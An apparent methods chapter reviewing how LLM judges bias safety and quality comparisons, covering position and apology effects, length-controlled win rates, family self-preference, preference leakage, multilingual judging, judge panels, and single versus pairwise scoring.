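With w at 70 per cent and s at 40 per cent, the averaged win rate is 62 per cent. Differences between interventions shrink by the same factor of 1 − s, so the researcher needs more prompts to detect them.

Turning reversals into ties seems to discard little useful information. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench, a set of response pairs with reference verdicts. Verdicts that stayed the same when the response order was swapped matched the reference 60 to 69 per cent of the time, compared with 47 to 51 per cent, or about chance, for the original verdicts that the swap reversed. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Soumik found that swapping the order and counting reversals as ties raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human preferences by 4.7 points, but the gain was not statistically significant after correction for the study's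 20 comparisons.

### Surface features in safety comparisons

In most tests of these effects, researchers ask the judge which answer is better. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked which was safer, as researchers studying an intervention might. Safety annotators wrote 576 prompts. The researchers collected answers from five older models and grouped them into 2,303 pairs. Half of the pairs concerned child sexual abuse material, and the rest concerned sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation or self-harm. The 11 judges came from the Llama 3, Claude 3, GPT-4, Command R and Mistral families. The researchers gave them two worked examples and instructed them to declare a tie if both answers were equally safe.

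Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested five surface features: apology, authority, "halo", verbosity and position. They tested apology by putting a sentence of regret and refusal before an answer but keeping the whole answer, including any harmful content. They tested authority by adding a fake source, and "halo" by adding a closing offer to help with something else. They tested verbosity by having Command R lengthen the answer without changing its meaning, and position by swapping the answers.

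They tested each feature in two ways. In tie detection, the judge compared an answer with an altered copy of itself, so the correct verdict was always a tie. The score is the percentage of pairs the altered copy won minus the percentage it lost. In the win-rate test, the judge compared answers from two models. They altered all of one model's answers and measured how many points its win rate changed. Positive numbers in the table favour the apology, the first position or the longer text.

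| Judge | Apology: copies | Apology: win rate | Position: copies | Position: win rate | Length: copies | Length: win rate | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 9 | 18 | 8 | 0 | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 12 | 64 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 66% |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 62% |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | −36 | 0 | 8 | −1 | 62% |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 | 0 | −12 | −5 | −1 | 68% |
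| Mixtral 8x7B | 40 | 5 | 1 | −1 | −22 | −2 | 65% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 | −1 | −16 | −5 | 0 | 70% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −11 | −29 | −12 | −1 | 66% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | 5 | −4 | −25 | −1 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | 0 | −15 | −14 | −1 | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | 76 | 12 | 1 | −23 | −9 | −1 | 69% |

When the answers were nearly identical, GPT-4 Turbo's net preference for the apology was 97 points, and nine of the 11 judges favoured it by at least 39. In the win-rate test, the same apology changed results by at most 15 points.

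A modest advantage for answers that contain an apology would explain this difference. An answer and its copy differ only in the apology, so even a small advantage decides the pair unless the judge calls a tie. When the answers come from different models, a small advantage decides only the close pairs. If a model clearly wins 40 of 100 pairs, clearly loses 40 and splits the other 20 evenly, adding an apology to all its answers can win it at most 10 more pairs, which would raise its win rate from 50 to 60 per cent. Comparisons between an original model and an edited version probably include more close pairs than comparisons between unrelated models, because the edit leaves many answers almost unchanged. An apology could therefore shift the win rate of an intervention by more than 15 points.

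Position had the opposite pattern. In tie detection, swapping two identical answers had little effect on most judges, probably because they detected the match and returned a tie. Llama 3 8B and Command R often failed to do this. When the answers came from different models, their order changed the win rate by at least 12 points for seven of the 11 judges. The change was 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku, which favoured the second answer.

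The same contrast helps explain a disagreement between later studies. Soumik tested five judges on pairs of identical answers and concluded that position effects had become negligible, since none favoured either position by more than 4 points. But one of those judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a large position effect when Norman and colleagues tested it on pairs of different answers. Researchers should therefore measure the position effect on real pairs, since a test with identical answers can miss it.

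The fake source usually hurt an answer, by up to 48 points in comparisons between copies and up to 8 points in win rate. The closing offer of help changed win rates by at most 2 points.

An apology might make an answer safer in one respect, by signalling disapproval. The MLCommons scheme described earlier grades approval of a harmful act separately from help with it. An apology might improve the grade for approval, but it would not improve the grade for help, because the harmful content is still there. Signalling disapproval also can't be the reason Command R penalised the apology by 49 points. Judges that apply the same instruction shouldn't differ so much over one sentence.

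In an intervention study, apologies usually come with real refusals, so a judge can reach the right verdict by responding to the apology instead of the refusal. A researcher can check this by removing opening apologies from both models' answers and judging the pairs again. If much of the win rate disappears even though the refusals remain, that part came from the wording.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also compared the judges' verdicts with those of trained annotators. Overall agreement was between 62 and 71 per cent. It was highest on child sexual abuse material, where the best judge reached 78 per cent, and below 60 per cent for almost every judge on self-harm. The two annotators who labelled each pair about child sexual abuse agreed 97 per cent of the time, so ambiguity in those pairs explains little of the gap. Some of the gap may arise because the annotators were encouraged to pick the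 higher-quality answer when both were equally safe, whereas the judges had to call a tie.

Agreement with human annotators was a poor predictor of robustness. Llama 3 70B agreed with them most often, but when comparing two copies of the same answer, it favoured the one with an apology by 66 points. Command R Plus and Command R tied for the lowest agreement, yet the apology barely affected Command R Plus's verdicts. If most of the safe answers in a human-labelled set contain apologies, a judge can score well on the set just by favouring answers that apologise.

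These effects are much larger than the variation between repeated runs. Even at the most deterministic setting, GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7 per cent of its verdicts when Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant reran it, but no judge's win rates changed by more than one percentage point. All 11 judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the effects may differ in size for newer models, though both tests are easy to repeat on any judge.

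Formatting can affect verdicts even more than these features. Soumik compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, with headings, bold text and lists. GPT-4o preferred the markdown version by 10 points, and the other four judges preferred it by 40 to 76. On a subset of 30 pairs, two people chose markdown 57 per cent of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73 to 97 per cent. An intervention that changes how often a model uses lists could therefore change its win rate without changing the content of its answers, and a judge may even reward style over correctness.

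### Length and length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the judge and the fixed baseline. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed that the benchmark's win rates depend strongly on length by telling models to answer either concisely or in as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo had a win rate of 22.9 per cent against its own standard answers when told to be concise and 64.3 per cent when told to be detailed.

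To correct for this, Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference on each instruction:

P(model preferred) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

length term = φ × tanh(length difference / standard deviation of length differences)

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability. The model term is the model's general advantage over the baseline, and the instruction term allows for instructions that are unusually hard or easy for the baseline. The coefficient φ is the strength of the length effect for that model. The tanh function flattens for large inputs, so making a very long answer even longer has little effect.

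The length-adjusted win rate is calculated by setting the fitted regression's length term to zero for every instruction, recalculating the preferences and averaging them. It estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's, and it can still be read as an ordinary win rate.

For example, suppose that on one instruction the model term is −0.2, the instruction term is zero, φ is 0.8 and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.8 × 0.76, or 0.61, and the predicted preference for the model is 60 per cent. Setting the length term to zero leaves only −0.2, which lowers the predicted preference to 45 per cent and makes the baseline the likely winner.

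The correction cut the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rate from 41 points to 10.

| Model | Concise: before / after | Standard: before / after | Detailed: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 / 41.9 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 64.3 / 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 23.0 | 18.3 / 23.7 | 24.6 / 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 / 21.6 | 15.8 / 30.2 | 23.2 / 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 18.2 | 15.7 / 25.3 | 24.4 / 30.3 |

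The correction worked less well for some other models. The range fell only from 13.8 to 12.2 points for the older GPT-4 and from 15.2 to 12.1 for Claude 2.1. The improvement was larger relative to the size of the win rates. The older GPT-4's detailed answers had won 2.5 times as often as its concise ones, and afterwards they won 1.6 times as often. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, which suggests that it removed more bias than real differences in quality, at least for comparisons of general usefulness.

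Later work found that a model could still raise its corrected win rate by writing answers of the right length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) told one model to write answers of different lengths, and the model's corrected win rate varied between 23 and 29 per cent. The regression is also less reliable when a fine-tuned model's answers are almost always much longer than the baseline's, because there are then few or no answers of equal length to fit it to. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises this problem for one of its own fine-tuned models, whose answers had grown by an average of 1,883 characters.

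Correcting win rates for length may also discount real quality, because longer answers often contain more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides an answer's quality into "desirability", which is independent of length and covers properties such as correctness and toxicity, and "information mass", the amount of information, which depends on length. In its experiments, length affected verdicts mainly through information mass. If so, setting the length term to zero removes some of the credit an answer gets for being more informative. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the researcher wants to compare the models as if their answers were equally long. That assumption makes sense for a fine-tuned model that pads its answers, but not for one that adds a warning the user needs.

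For safety interventions, a bigger problem is that correcting for length can hide over-refusal, because refusals are short. Suppose an edited model refuses half of a set of harmless requests in one line each and loses all of those comparisons. On the other half, its answers are as good and as long as the baseline's, and it wins half of the comparisons. Its raw win rate is 25 per cent. Because all the extra losses come with short answers, a regression can attribute them to length and return a corrected win rate close to 50 per cent.

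To test the length correction, Dubois and colleagues deliberately cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, keeping only good ones of about the baseline's length. The raw win rate was 3.7 per cent, but the corrected rate was 25.9 per cent. Adding a penalty on large values of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2 per cent, still more than three times the raw rate. On dangerous requests, where short refusals would win, the error would go the other way, and the correction could remove part of a real gain in safety. Researchers should therefore report both the raw and corrected win rates, along with the share of answers that are refusals.

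Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's results also cast doubt on the need for a length correction in safety comparisons. When they lengthened answers without changing the meaning, no judge's win rates moved by more than 2 points. In tie detection, seven of the 11 judges favoured the shorter answer by 5 to 25 points. Llama 3 70B and Command R both favoured the longer one by 8 points, but Command R had written the longer versions and may have preferred its own phrasing.

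Some judges, however, still favor one length over another when the meaning is held fixed. Soumik had judges compare answers with versions that were about 2.8 times as long but meant to be equally good. Llama 3.3 70B preferred the longer version by 44 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro by 40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 24, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter one by 12. GPT-4o, the only judge also used by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, slightly preferred the shorter version in both studies. The studies' results may differ partly because Soumik's judges compared general quality and Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's compared safety, but most of the judges were also different.

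Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdicts for any of their 21 judges, including the same Llama 3.3 70B. Their pairs were ordinary answers that also differed in content, and those differences could have offset a preference for padding. To learn how a particular judge responds to length, a researcher should lengthen some of the study's own answers and test the judge on them.

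### Preference for related models

Judges also tend to favour text from their own model or its relatives, an effect known as self-preference or family preference. The effect is easy to overestimate, since a Qwen judge may prefer Qwen's answers to those of other models because they are better. Awuni and colleagues separated this bias from answer quality by comparing how different judges treated the same family's answers.

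The study used 194 prompts and four model families. Every family judged every pairing of answers in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. Qwen's answers won 62.0 per cent of their comparisons when Qwen was the judge and 54.4 per cent when the other families were, a family preference of 7.6 points. Comparing the win rate Qwen gave its own answers with the average win rate it gave the other families' answers would have produced a figure of 16 points. By the first method, which is better, the preference ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma and averaged 6.7. Adding human judgments of quality to the analysis did not reduce the preference.

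Familiarity may partly explain why judges prefer text from their own model family. On average, the judges assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own family as to text from others. When Awuni and colleagues included this difference in their regression, the coefficient for family preference fell by 61 per cent. Something else could make a text both predictable and appealing to the judge, so this doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference.

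Not every model family shows self-preference. *Play Favorites* (2025), which used absolute scores, found that GPT and Claude judges scored models from their own families too highly, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. Self-preference also does not always change rankings. Dubois and colleagues ranked five models with GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges and got the same order each time. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5 per cent, while GPT-4 gave it 32.7 per cent. But Mistral Large also gave GPT-3.5 a win rate about 10 points higher than GPT-4 did, so only part of the difference looks like self-preference.

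An edited model and its original belong to the same family, so when a researcher compares them directly, most of the judge's preference for that family should cancel. It will not cancel if the edited model was fine-tuned on the judge's own outputs. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small Mistral model on each set of answers. The same three models then judged the copies against each other on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval.

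The leakage score measures how much better a trained copy of a model does when its own teacher is the judge. In the simplest case, a score of 20 per cent means that each copy wins 60 per cent of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40 per cent when the other copy's teacher does. The score for the GPT-4o and Gemini copies was 23.6 per cent, which would correspond to win rates of about 62 and 38 per cent, so the winner would depend on which teacher judged. The score for GPT-4o and Llama was about zero, so not every pair of teachers produces this effect.

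The score depended heavily on how the trained model learned from the judge. It was 23.6 per cent after supervised fine-tuning on the judge's answers and 5.2 per cent after DPO on pairs the judge had only labelled. It was 8.9 per cent when the judge was a close relative of the teacher and 2.8 per cent when it was an older model from the same company. Leakage also grew steadily with the share of training data that came from the teacher, and no share was small enough to be safe.

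The judges identified their own students' answers little better than chance, so recognition probably does not explain why they favoured those answers. A small trained classifier, however, identified which teacher's student had written an answer 82.4 per cent of the time, so the answers still carried traces of the teacher. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent, and removing their formatting cut it to 9.8 per cent.

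Safety fine-tunes are often trained on example refusals written by a strong LLM. If the same LLM then judges the result, part of the fine-tuned model's win rate may come from refusing in the judge's own style. The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a family that supplied neither the training answers nor the preference labels. Telling the judge to be fair is unlikely to be enough. On human-labelled pairs, Li and colleagues found that a warning in the prompt increased the bias from 17.8 to 18.3 points, while adjusting the judge's scores with a separate calibration set reduced it to 7.3.

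### Judging in several languages

Safety researchers often test whether an intervention made in English also works in other languages. The LLM judge may be less accurate in those languages and also favour one language over another. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, measured both effects with 11,478 multiple-choice questions, each professionally translated from English into 14 languages. They showed seven judges, including GPT-5.1, a correct and an incorrect answer to each question and asked which was better.

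When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and worst in Swahili and Yoruba, where some judges did barely better than chance. The gaps between languages were smaller for mathematics and engineering than for subjects such as psychology and business.

An inaccurate judge pulls a win rate towards 50 per cent. Suppose a fine-tune gives the better answer on 80 per cent of prompts in every language. A judge that picks the better answer 90 per cent of the time in English would give it a win rate of 74 per cent. If the same judge is right only 55 per cent of the time in Yoruba, the win rate there would be 53 per cent. A researcher might conclude that the intervention had failed to transfer to Yoruba, when the gap came entirely from the judge's lower accuracy. Testing the judge on a few hundred human-labelled pairs in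 each language would help distinguish a failed intervention from an inaccurate judge.

When the question was in English, most judges favoured an English answer over one in another language, even though the prompt told them to ignore the language. Zhou and colleagues measured this by comparing the judges' accuracy when the correct answer was in English with their accuracy when it was in the other language. If a judge is right 90 per cent of the time in the first case and 70 per cent in the second, it picks the English answer in 60 per cent of all pairs. When the question was in the other language, the judges differed. Aya Expanse, a model built for multilingual use, almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus, a multilingual model trained for judging, almost always favoured the language of the question.

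An intervention can change which language a model answers in, which might affect a judge's verdict. Suppose a safety edit made mostly with English data causes a model to refuse Swahili requests in English. One judge might reward the switch and another penalise it, even if both agreed with the refusal. Researchers should count such switches separately, or translate the answers into one language before judging them.

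Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the judges preferred some answers only because the text was more predictable to them. For M-Prometheus, predictability was only modestly related to preference, and the language of the answers explained some of the remaining variation, especially for languages with little training data such as Yoruba. All these tests used short answers to exam questions, so they show that the bias exists but don't measure how large it would be for long answers to dangerous requests.

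### Panels of judges

Because judges have different biases, researchers sometimes take the majority vote of a panel. This works best when the biases point in opposite directions. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant built one panel from the larger model of each family, another from the smaller models, and a third from just three judges whose biases were chosen to offset each other. The third consisted of Command R Plus, which was almost unaffected by wording; Llama 3 70B, which favoured the first position; and Claude 3 Sonnet, which favoured the second by a similar amount.

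The three-judge panel was the most robust and much less sensitive to surface features than a typical single judge, but apologies and position still affected its verdicts. It agreed with people 70 per cent of the time, no more often than Llama 3 70B alone. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose the three judges after seeing how they behaved on the same data, so the panel might do worse on new pairs. A majority vote can't remove a bias that most members share. Nine of the 11 judges favoured apologies, so a panel chosen without regard to this would probably favour them too.

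Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far such overlap reduces the value of a panel. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of φ̄, the panel is worth about this many independent judges:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ̄)

Nine LLMs from seven families judged 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, a set of answers with known preferences. The average correlation between their errors was 0.44, so the nine votes were worth about two independent ones. The panel was right on 92.7 per cent of the pairs, and its best member on 95.5 per cent. Without human labels, a researcher may not know which judge is best, so a panel can still be safer than a judge picked at random. But unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems. In a separate test on the logical relation between two sentences, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9 per cent of them.

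Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem, since each of the three most strongly correlated pairs in that test combined judges from different families. It can still help reduce the effect of judges favouring models from their own family. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5 per cent of comparisons had a different outcome when one judge on the panel shared a family with one of the two models than when the panel was balanced across all four families.

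## The same judge scoring answers singly and in pairs

Researchers can learn how much of the disagreement between harm rates and win rates comes from comparison itself by having one LLM judge the same answers singly and in pairs. In some of these tests, pairwise verdicts depend on irrelevant features that barely affect single scores, while in others they reflect real differences that don't show up in single scores. Comparing two answers may magnify any small difference between them, which would explain both results.

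### Irrelevant features

Tripathi and colleagues added irrelevant features to answers and measured how this affected the same judges' verdicts when they scored answers singly and in pairs. In one test, they used 400 prompts that each combined a question with three formatting instructions, such as "reply in exactly 3 paragraphs". GPT-4 wrote an answer that followed all three, then rewrote it to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering while still following them. The judges had to assess only the formatting, so the right verdict was a tie.

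In the other test, each judge first chose between two models' answers to a question from MT-Bench. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing answer in one of the three styles, with instructions not to correct any errors. One answer wrongly gave the number of people who boarded a bus as 15, and o3-mini called this "indisputable" in the assertive version. The verdict counted as flipped if the judge now preferred the rewritten answer.

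The four judges were a small and a large model from each of two families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. For absolute scoring, they graded each answer from 1 to 7. For pairwise comparison, they chose one answer or a tie, and the researchers combined the results from both answer orders. The flip rates below are averages over the three styles.

| Judge | Flips, single scores | Flips, pairwise | Ties on equal answers, single scores | Ties on equal answers, pairwise |
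|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

About 35 per cent of pairwise verdicts flipped, compared with 9 per cent of verdicts based on single scores. The larger judges did no better than the small ones.

Some of the flips may have been justified. Assertiveness, wordiness and flattery are very different, yet their pairwise flip rates were almost identical, at 35.5, 35.2 and 34.9 per cent. That could happen if much of the effect came from o3-mini improving the prose of weaker models. The study didn't include a neutral rewrite, which would have tested this. The formatting test is less open to this objection because a program checked whether the answers followed the instructions.

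### How much of the robustness is coarseness

High tie rates don't by themselves show that absolute scoring resists irrelevant features, because the scale may be too coarse to register them. For example, a judge that gave every answer a 5 would never flip its verdict and would always declare a tie between equal answers.

Suppose assertive wording raises a judge's impression of an answer by 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, and the judge rounds to a whole number. An answer at 5.2 moves to 5.3 and still gets a 5. If impressions are spread evenly between whole numbers, the wording changes one rounded score in ten, so 90 per cent of the pairs tie. A judge that compares the two versions directly and avoids ties could pick the assertive one every time. The same bias would then produce tie rates of 90 per cent with single scoring and zero with direct comparison, close to those in the table.

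Rounding doesn't remove the bias from an average, however, because one answer in ten gains a whole point and the mean score still rises by 0.1. The change in the mean absolute score is proportional to the bias, whereas the pairwise win rate goes from 50 to 100 per cent.

Tripathi and colleagues calculated their single scores by weighting each grade by its probability. This normally gives fractional scores, which seldom match exactly. Tie rates of 85 to 93 per cent therefore suggest that they rounded the scores before comparing them or that the judges put nearly all their probability on one grade.

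Averaging over a judge's possible grades recovers some of the information lost by keeping only the most probable one. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had GPT-4o grade answers from 1 to 9 on RewardBench. When the score was its most probable grade, 17 per cent of pairs tied. The probability-weighted average picked the right answer in 72 per cent of those ties. Using the average raised overall accuracy from 84.0 to 88.0 per cent, which closed more than half of the gap with direct comparison, at 90.5 per cent. Lengthening the scale to 99 grades did not reduce ties, and GPT-4o's most probable grades tied on 20 per cent of pairs.

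In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) measured how often one judge's single scores and pairwise verdicts conflict, including cases where only one format gives a tie. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and a five-point scale, the conflict rate was 23.3 per cent. Their method, which uses a finer scale and probability-weighted scores, reduced it to 14.9 per cent, leaving nearly two thirds of the conflicts. The method also combines pairwise verdicts differently, so the finer scores may not account for the whole reduction.

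Tripathi and colleagues also have evidence that their single scores were not merely coarse. They compared an answer that followed all three formatting instructions with answers that broke one, two or all three. Single scores and pairwise verdicts both usually ranked the fully compliant answer higher. When the researchers made the other answers more assertive, pairwise verdicts became much less accurate, especially for answers that broke only one or two instructions, while single scores stayed about as accurate as before. The single scores could therefore reflect a real fault while being largely unaffected by tone. But a broken instruction is a clear fault, and the test doesn't show that single scores would reflect a subtle one.

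### Fifty verdicts on each pair

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to judge pairs of good answers to 29 questions. The questions covered ten kinds of task, including writing, coding, mathematics and ethics. For each question, each model compared the two answers 50 times in random order and separately scored each answer 50 times from 1 to 10, for a total of 8,700 judgments.

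For GPT-4o-mini, the mean scores for the two answers differed by an average of 0.19 points, and an average of 13.3 per cent of the pairwise verdicts differed from the majority verdict on the same question. For GPT-4.1-mini, the averages were 0.36 points and 13.9 per cent. Yagubyan concludes that forcing a choice can produce unstable winners when the scores differ little.

Instability is only half of the result. On a typical question the verdicts were very stable, with a median of 4 per cent in the minority for one judge and 6 per cent for the other. To see how surprising this is, suppose that a comparison did nothing more than produce two noisy single scores and pick the higher. If repeated scores for one answer vary with standard deviation σ, then:

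P(answer with the higher mean wins) = Φ(gap / (σ√2))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Yagubyan's σ is about 0.6 points, so gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 would give winning probabilities of 59 and 66 per cent. That would leave 41 and 34 per cent of the verdicts in the minority, around three times the observed shares. Comparison turned small differences in score into much firmer verdicts than the scores themselves would support. (The paper uses "A" both for a particular answer and for the answer shown first, so a position effect may account for some of the firmness.)

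The firm verdicts may still have been right. The paper reports that the score differences were not statistically significant, but it tested whether one model's answers scored higher across all 29 questions, not whether the two answers to any one question were equal. With 50 scores per answer, noise alone would produce an average gap of only about 0.1 points, so the judges did score some pairs differently. The answers also averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left little room to score the better one higher. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found similar crowding near the top of the scale, with some judges giving even rejected answers average scores between 7 and 8 out of 10.

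The percentages are rough because the study used only 29 questions and two small judges from one company. Most of the instability came from random sampling. At temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's output as repeatable as possible, the minority share fell to 2.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. The study has no independent measure of which answer was better.

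### Choosing the better answer

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had such a measure. The study, from March 2026, concerns systems that generate several answers to a prompt and use a judge to pick one. It took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with four answers to each, and compared GPT-5's scores with reference scores stored with the data. Landesberg measured the benefit of the judge's choices as a share of the greatest possible benefit:

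recovery = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of best answers − quality of random picks)

If random picks average 0.70 and the best answers average 0.80, a judge whose picks average 0.72 recovers 20 per cent of the possible gain.

GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values. Its scores tied in 67 per cent of comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, and recovery was 21.0 per cent. Landesberg then tested both formats on the same 7,000 pairs. When GPT-5 scored the answers singly, 59.8 per cent of pairs tied and recovery was 21.1 per cent. When it compared the answers directly, 3.9 per cent tied and recovery rose to 61.2 per cent.

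In 3,662 pairs, the judge gave both answers the same score when rating them singly, but the reference scores favoured one. Pairwise comparison named a winner in 98 per cent of these pairs, with an accuracy of 78.5 per cent, so it recovered real information that the single scores had lost. Its accuracy rose from 66 per cent where the real difference between the answers was smallest to 94 per cent where it was largest.

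Both recovery rates are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer. The advantage of comparison also disappeared in a stricter test where the judge compared all four answers with each other. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26.2 per cent of the possible gain with single scores and 12.3 per cent with comparisons. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 79.8 per cent with single scores and 68.6 per cent with comparisons. These samples are small, but they show that comparison doesn't always improve the choice.

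*PersEvalBench* (2026) tests whether judges can tell when an answer makes appropriate use of a user's history. Five judges assessed 403 pairs of answers, both by scoring each answer singly and by comparing the two. In each pair, one answer was right and the other contained a known error. Single scores put the right answer first in 63.0 per cent of pairs, tied in 35.9 per cent, and put the wrong answer first in only about 1 per cent. Pairwise verdicts were right in 89.0 per cent of pairs and wrong in about 11 per cent. Comparison therefore picked the right answer more often than single scores would have even with ties broken at random, which would bring them to 81 per cent. But when the two single scores differed, the right answer had the higher score about 98 per cent of the time.

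### Comparison as amplification

These findings are consistent if comparison amplifies small differences, whether or not they are relevant. Part of the reason is that a judge may be stricter on one run than on another. This adds noise to single scores, but it affects both answers in a pair equally and cancels out, so a small difference can decide the verdict. Qualities that the answers share also cancel out. If both are accurate and complete, the judge may be comparing mainly their tone.

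In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested both sides of this account by running the same judges on 319 deceptive pairs from LLMBar, in which the worse answer looks polished but doesn't do what the user asked, and 358 ordinary pairs from the chat section of RewardBench. Probability-weighted single scores made ties unlikely, so coarse grades can't explain the results. The table gives each judge's accuracy.

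| Judge | Deceptive pairs, single scores | Deceptive pairs, pairwise | Ordinary pairs, single scores | Ordinary pairs, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 76% | 88% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 68% | 92% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 89% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 90% | 94% |

Every judge was more accurate with single scores on the deceptive pairs and with comparison on the ordinary ones. When comparing the deceptive pairs, GPT-3.5 was right only 36 per cent of the time. Extra noise would have moved its accuracy towards 50 per cent, not well below it, so the judge was systematically choosing the polished answer.

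Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations that accompanied wrong pairwise verdicts and found that 64 correctly described the weakness of the answer the judge had chosen. Having the judge analyse each answer separately before comparing them raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the deceptive pairs from 68 to 78 per cent, the same as when it scored answers singly. This step lowered the model's accuracy on MT-Bench, a set of ordinary answers, from 67 to 64 per cent.

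The gap on deceptive pairs shrank as the judges improved. For GPT-4o it was only two points, or about six pairs, which could be chance. Current judges may be less easily misled, but neither Jeong and colleagues nor Tripathi and colleagues tested a model released after 2024.

Comparison also needs a judge that can use the second answer. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) tested 12 open models as judges of replies to hateful posts, and neither format was significantly better overall. Four of the models gave almost every reply the lowest score, which made nearly all their pairs ties. Qwen 2.5 72B, which did vary its scores, agreed better with experts on coherence when it scored replies singly (kappa 0.35) than when it compared them (kappa 0.25), where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The test may have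 favoured single scores, because the experts had also scored each reply separately and about half of the resulting pairs were ties.

The two formats may differ less on safety. In tests by Wang, Zhang and Choi, GPT-4o chose the preferred answer in RewardBench's safety pairs about 90 per cent of the time with averaged single scores and 91 per cent with comparison. Llama 3.1 8B chose it 81 per cent of the time with single scores and 78 per cent with comparison, when each format used the prompt that suited it best. Many of these pairs probably differed clearly in safety, so the judge didn't need a side-by-side comparison to amplify the difference, but an edited model and its original can differ much less.

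### Predictions for a small edit and a change of tone

The amplification account makes specific predictions about interventions. Suppose a safety edit repairs a share c of the answers and changes only the style of a share s, leaving the rest identical. The judge always prefers a repaired answer, calls identical answers a tie, and prefers the new style with probability q. The edited model's win rate is then:

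win rate = 50% + c/2 + s × (q − 50%)

Suppose the original model gives harmful answers to 20 of 200 prompts. The edit repairs eight of those answers, rewords 100 harmless ones without changing how safe they are, and leaves the other 92 unchanged. If the judge sees one answer at a time and labels each correctly, the harm rate falls from 10 to 6 per cent.

The win rate depends mostly on the rewording. It is 52 per cent if the judge has no preference between the two styles, 62 per cent if the judge picks the new wording 70 per cent of the time, and 42 per cent if the judge picks it 30 per cent of the time. The repairs add 2 points, while style preferences of this size add or remove 10. Style could also affect the single labels, but only for answers close to the line between harmless and harmful. If 1 per cent of the answers are that close, the measured harm rate would move by at most one point.

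Telling the judge to consider only safety may not prevent this. Tripathi and colleagues told their judges to assess only formatting, and tone still affected the pairwise verdicts. The preference for apologies in safety comparisons also suggests that such instructions may not be enough.

The same amplification helps when the edit makes a small but real improvement. Suppose the edit also removes the exact quantities from the 12 answers that are still harmful, making them harder to act on. A judge that labels each answer separately would still call all 12 harmful, so the harm rate would stay at 6 per cent. A judge that compares them with the originals could prefer all 12, which would raise the neutral win rate from 52 to 55 per cent. Comparison is therefore better at detecting partial progress, provided that the style stays the same.

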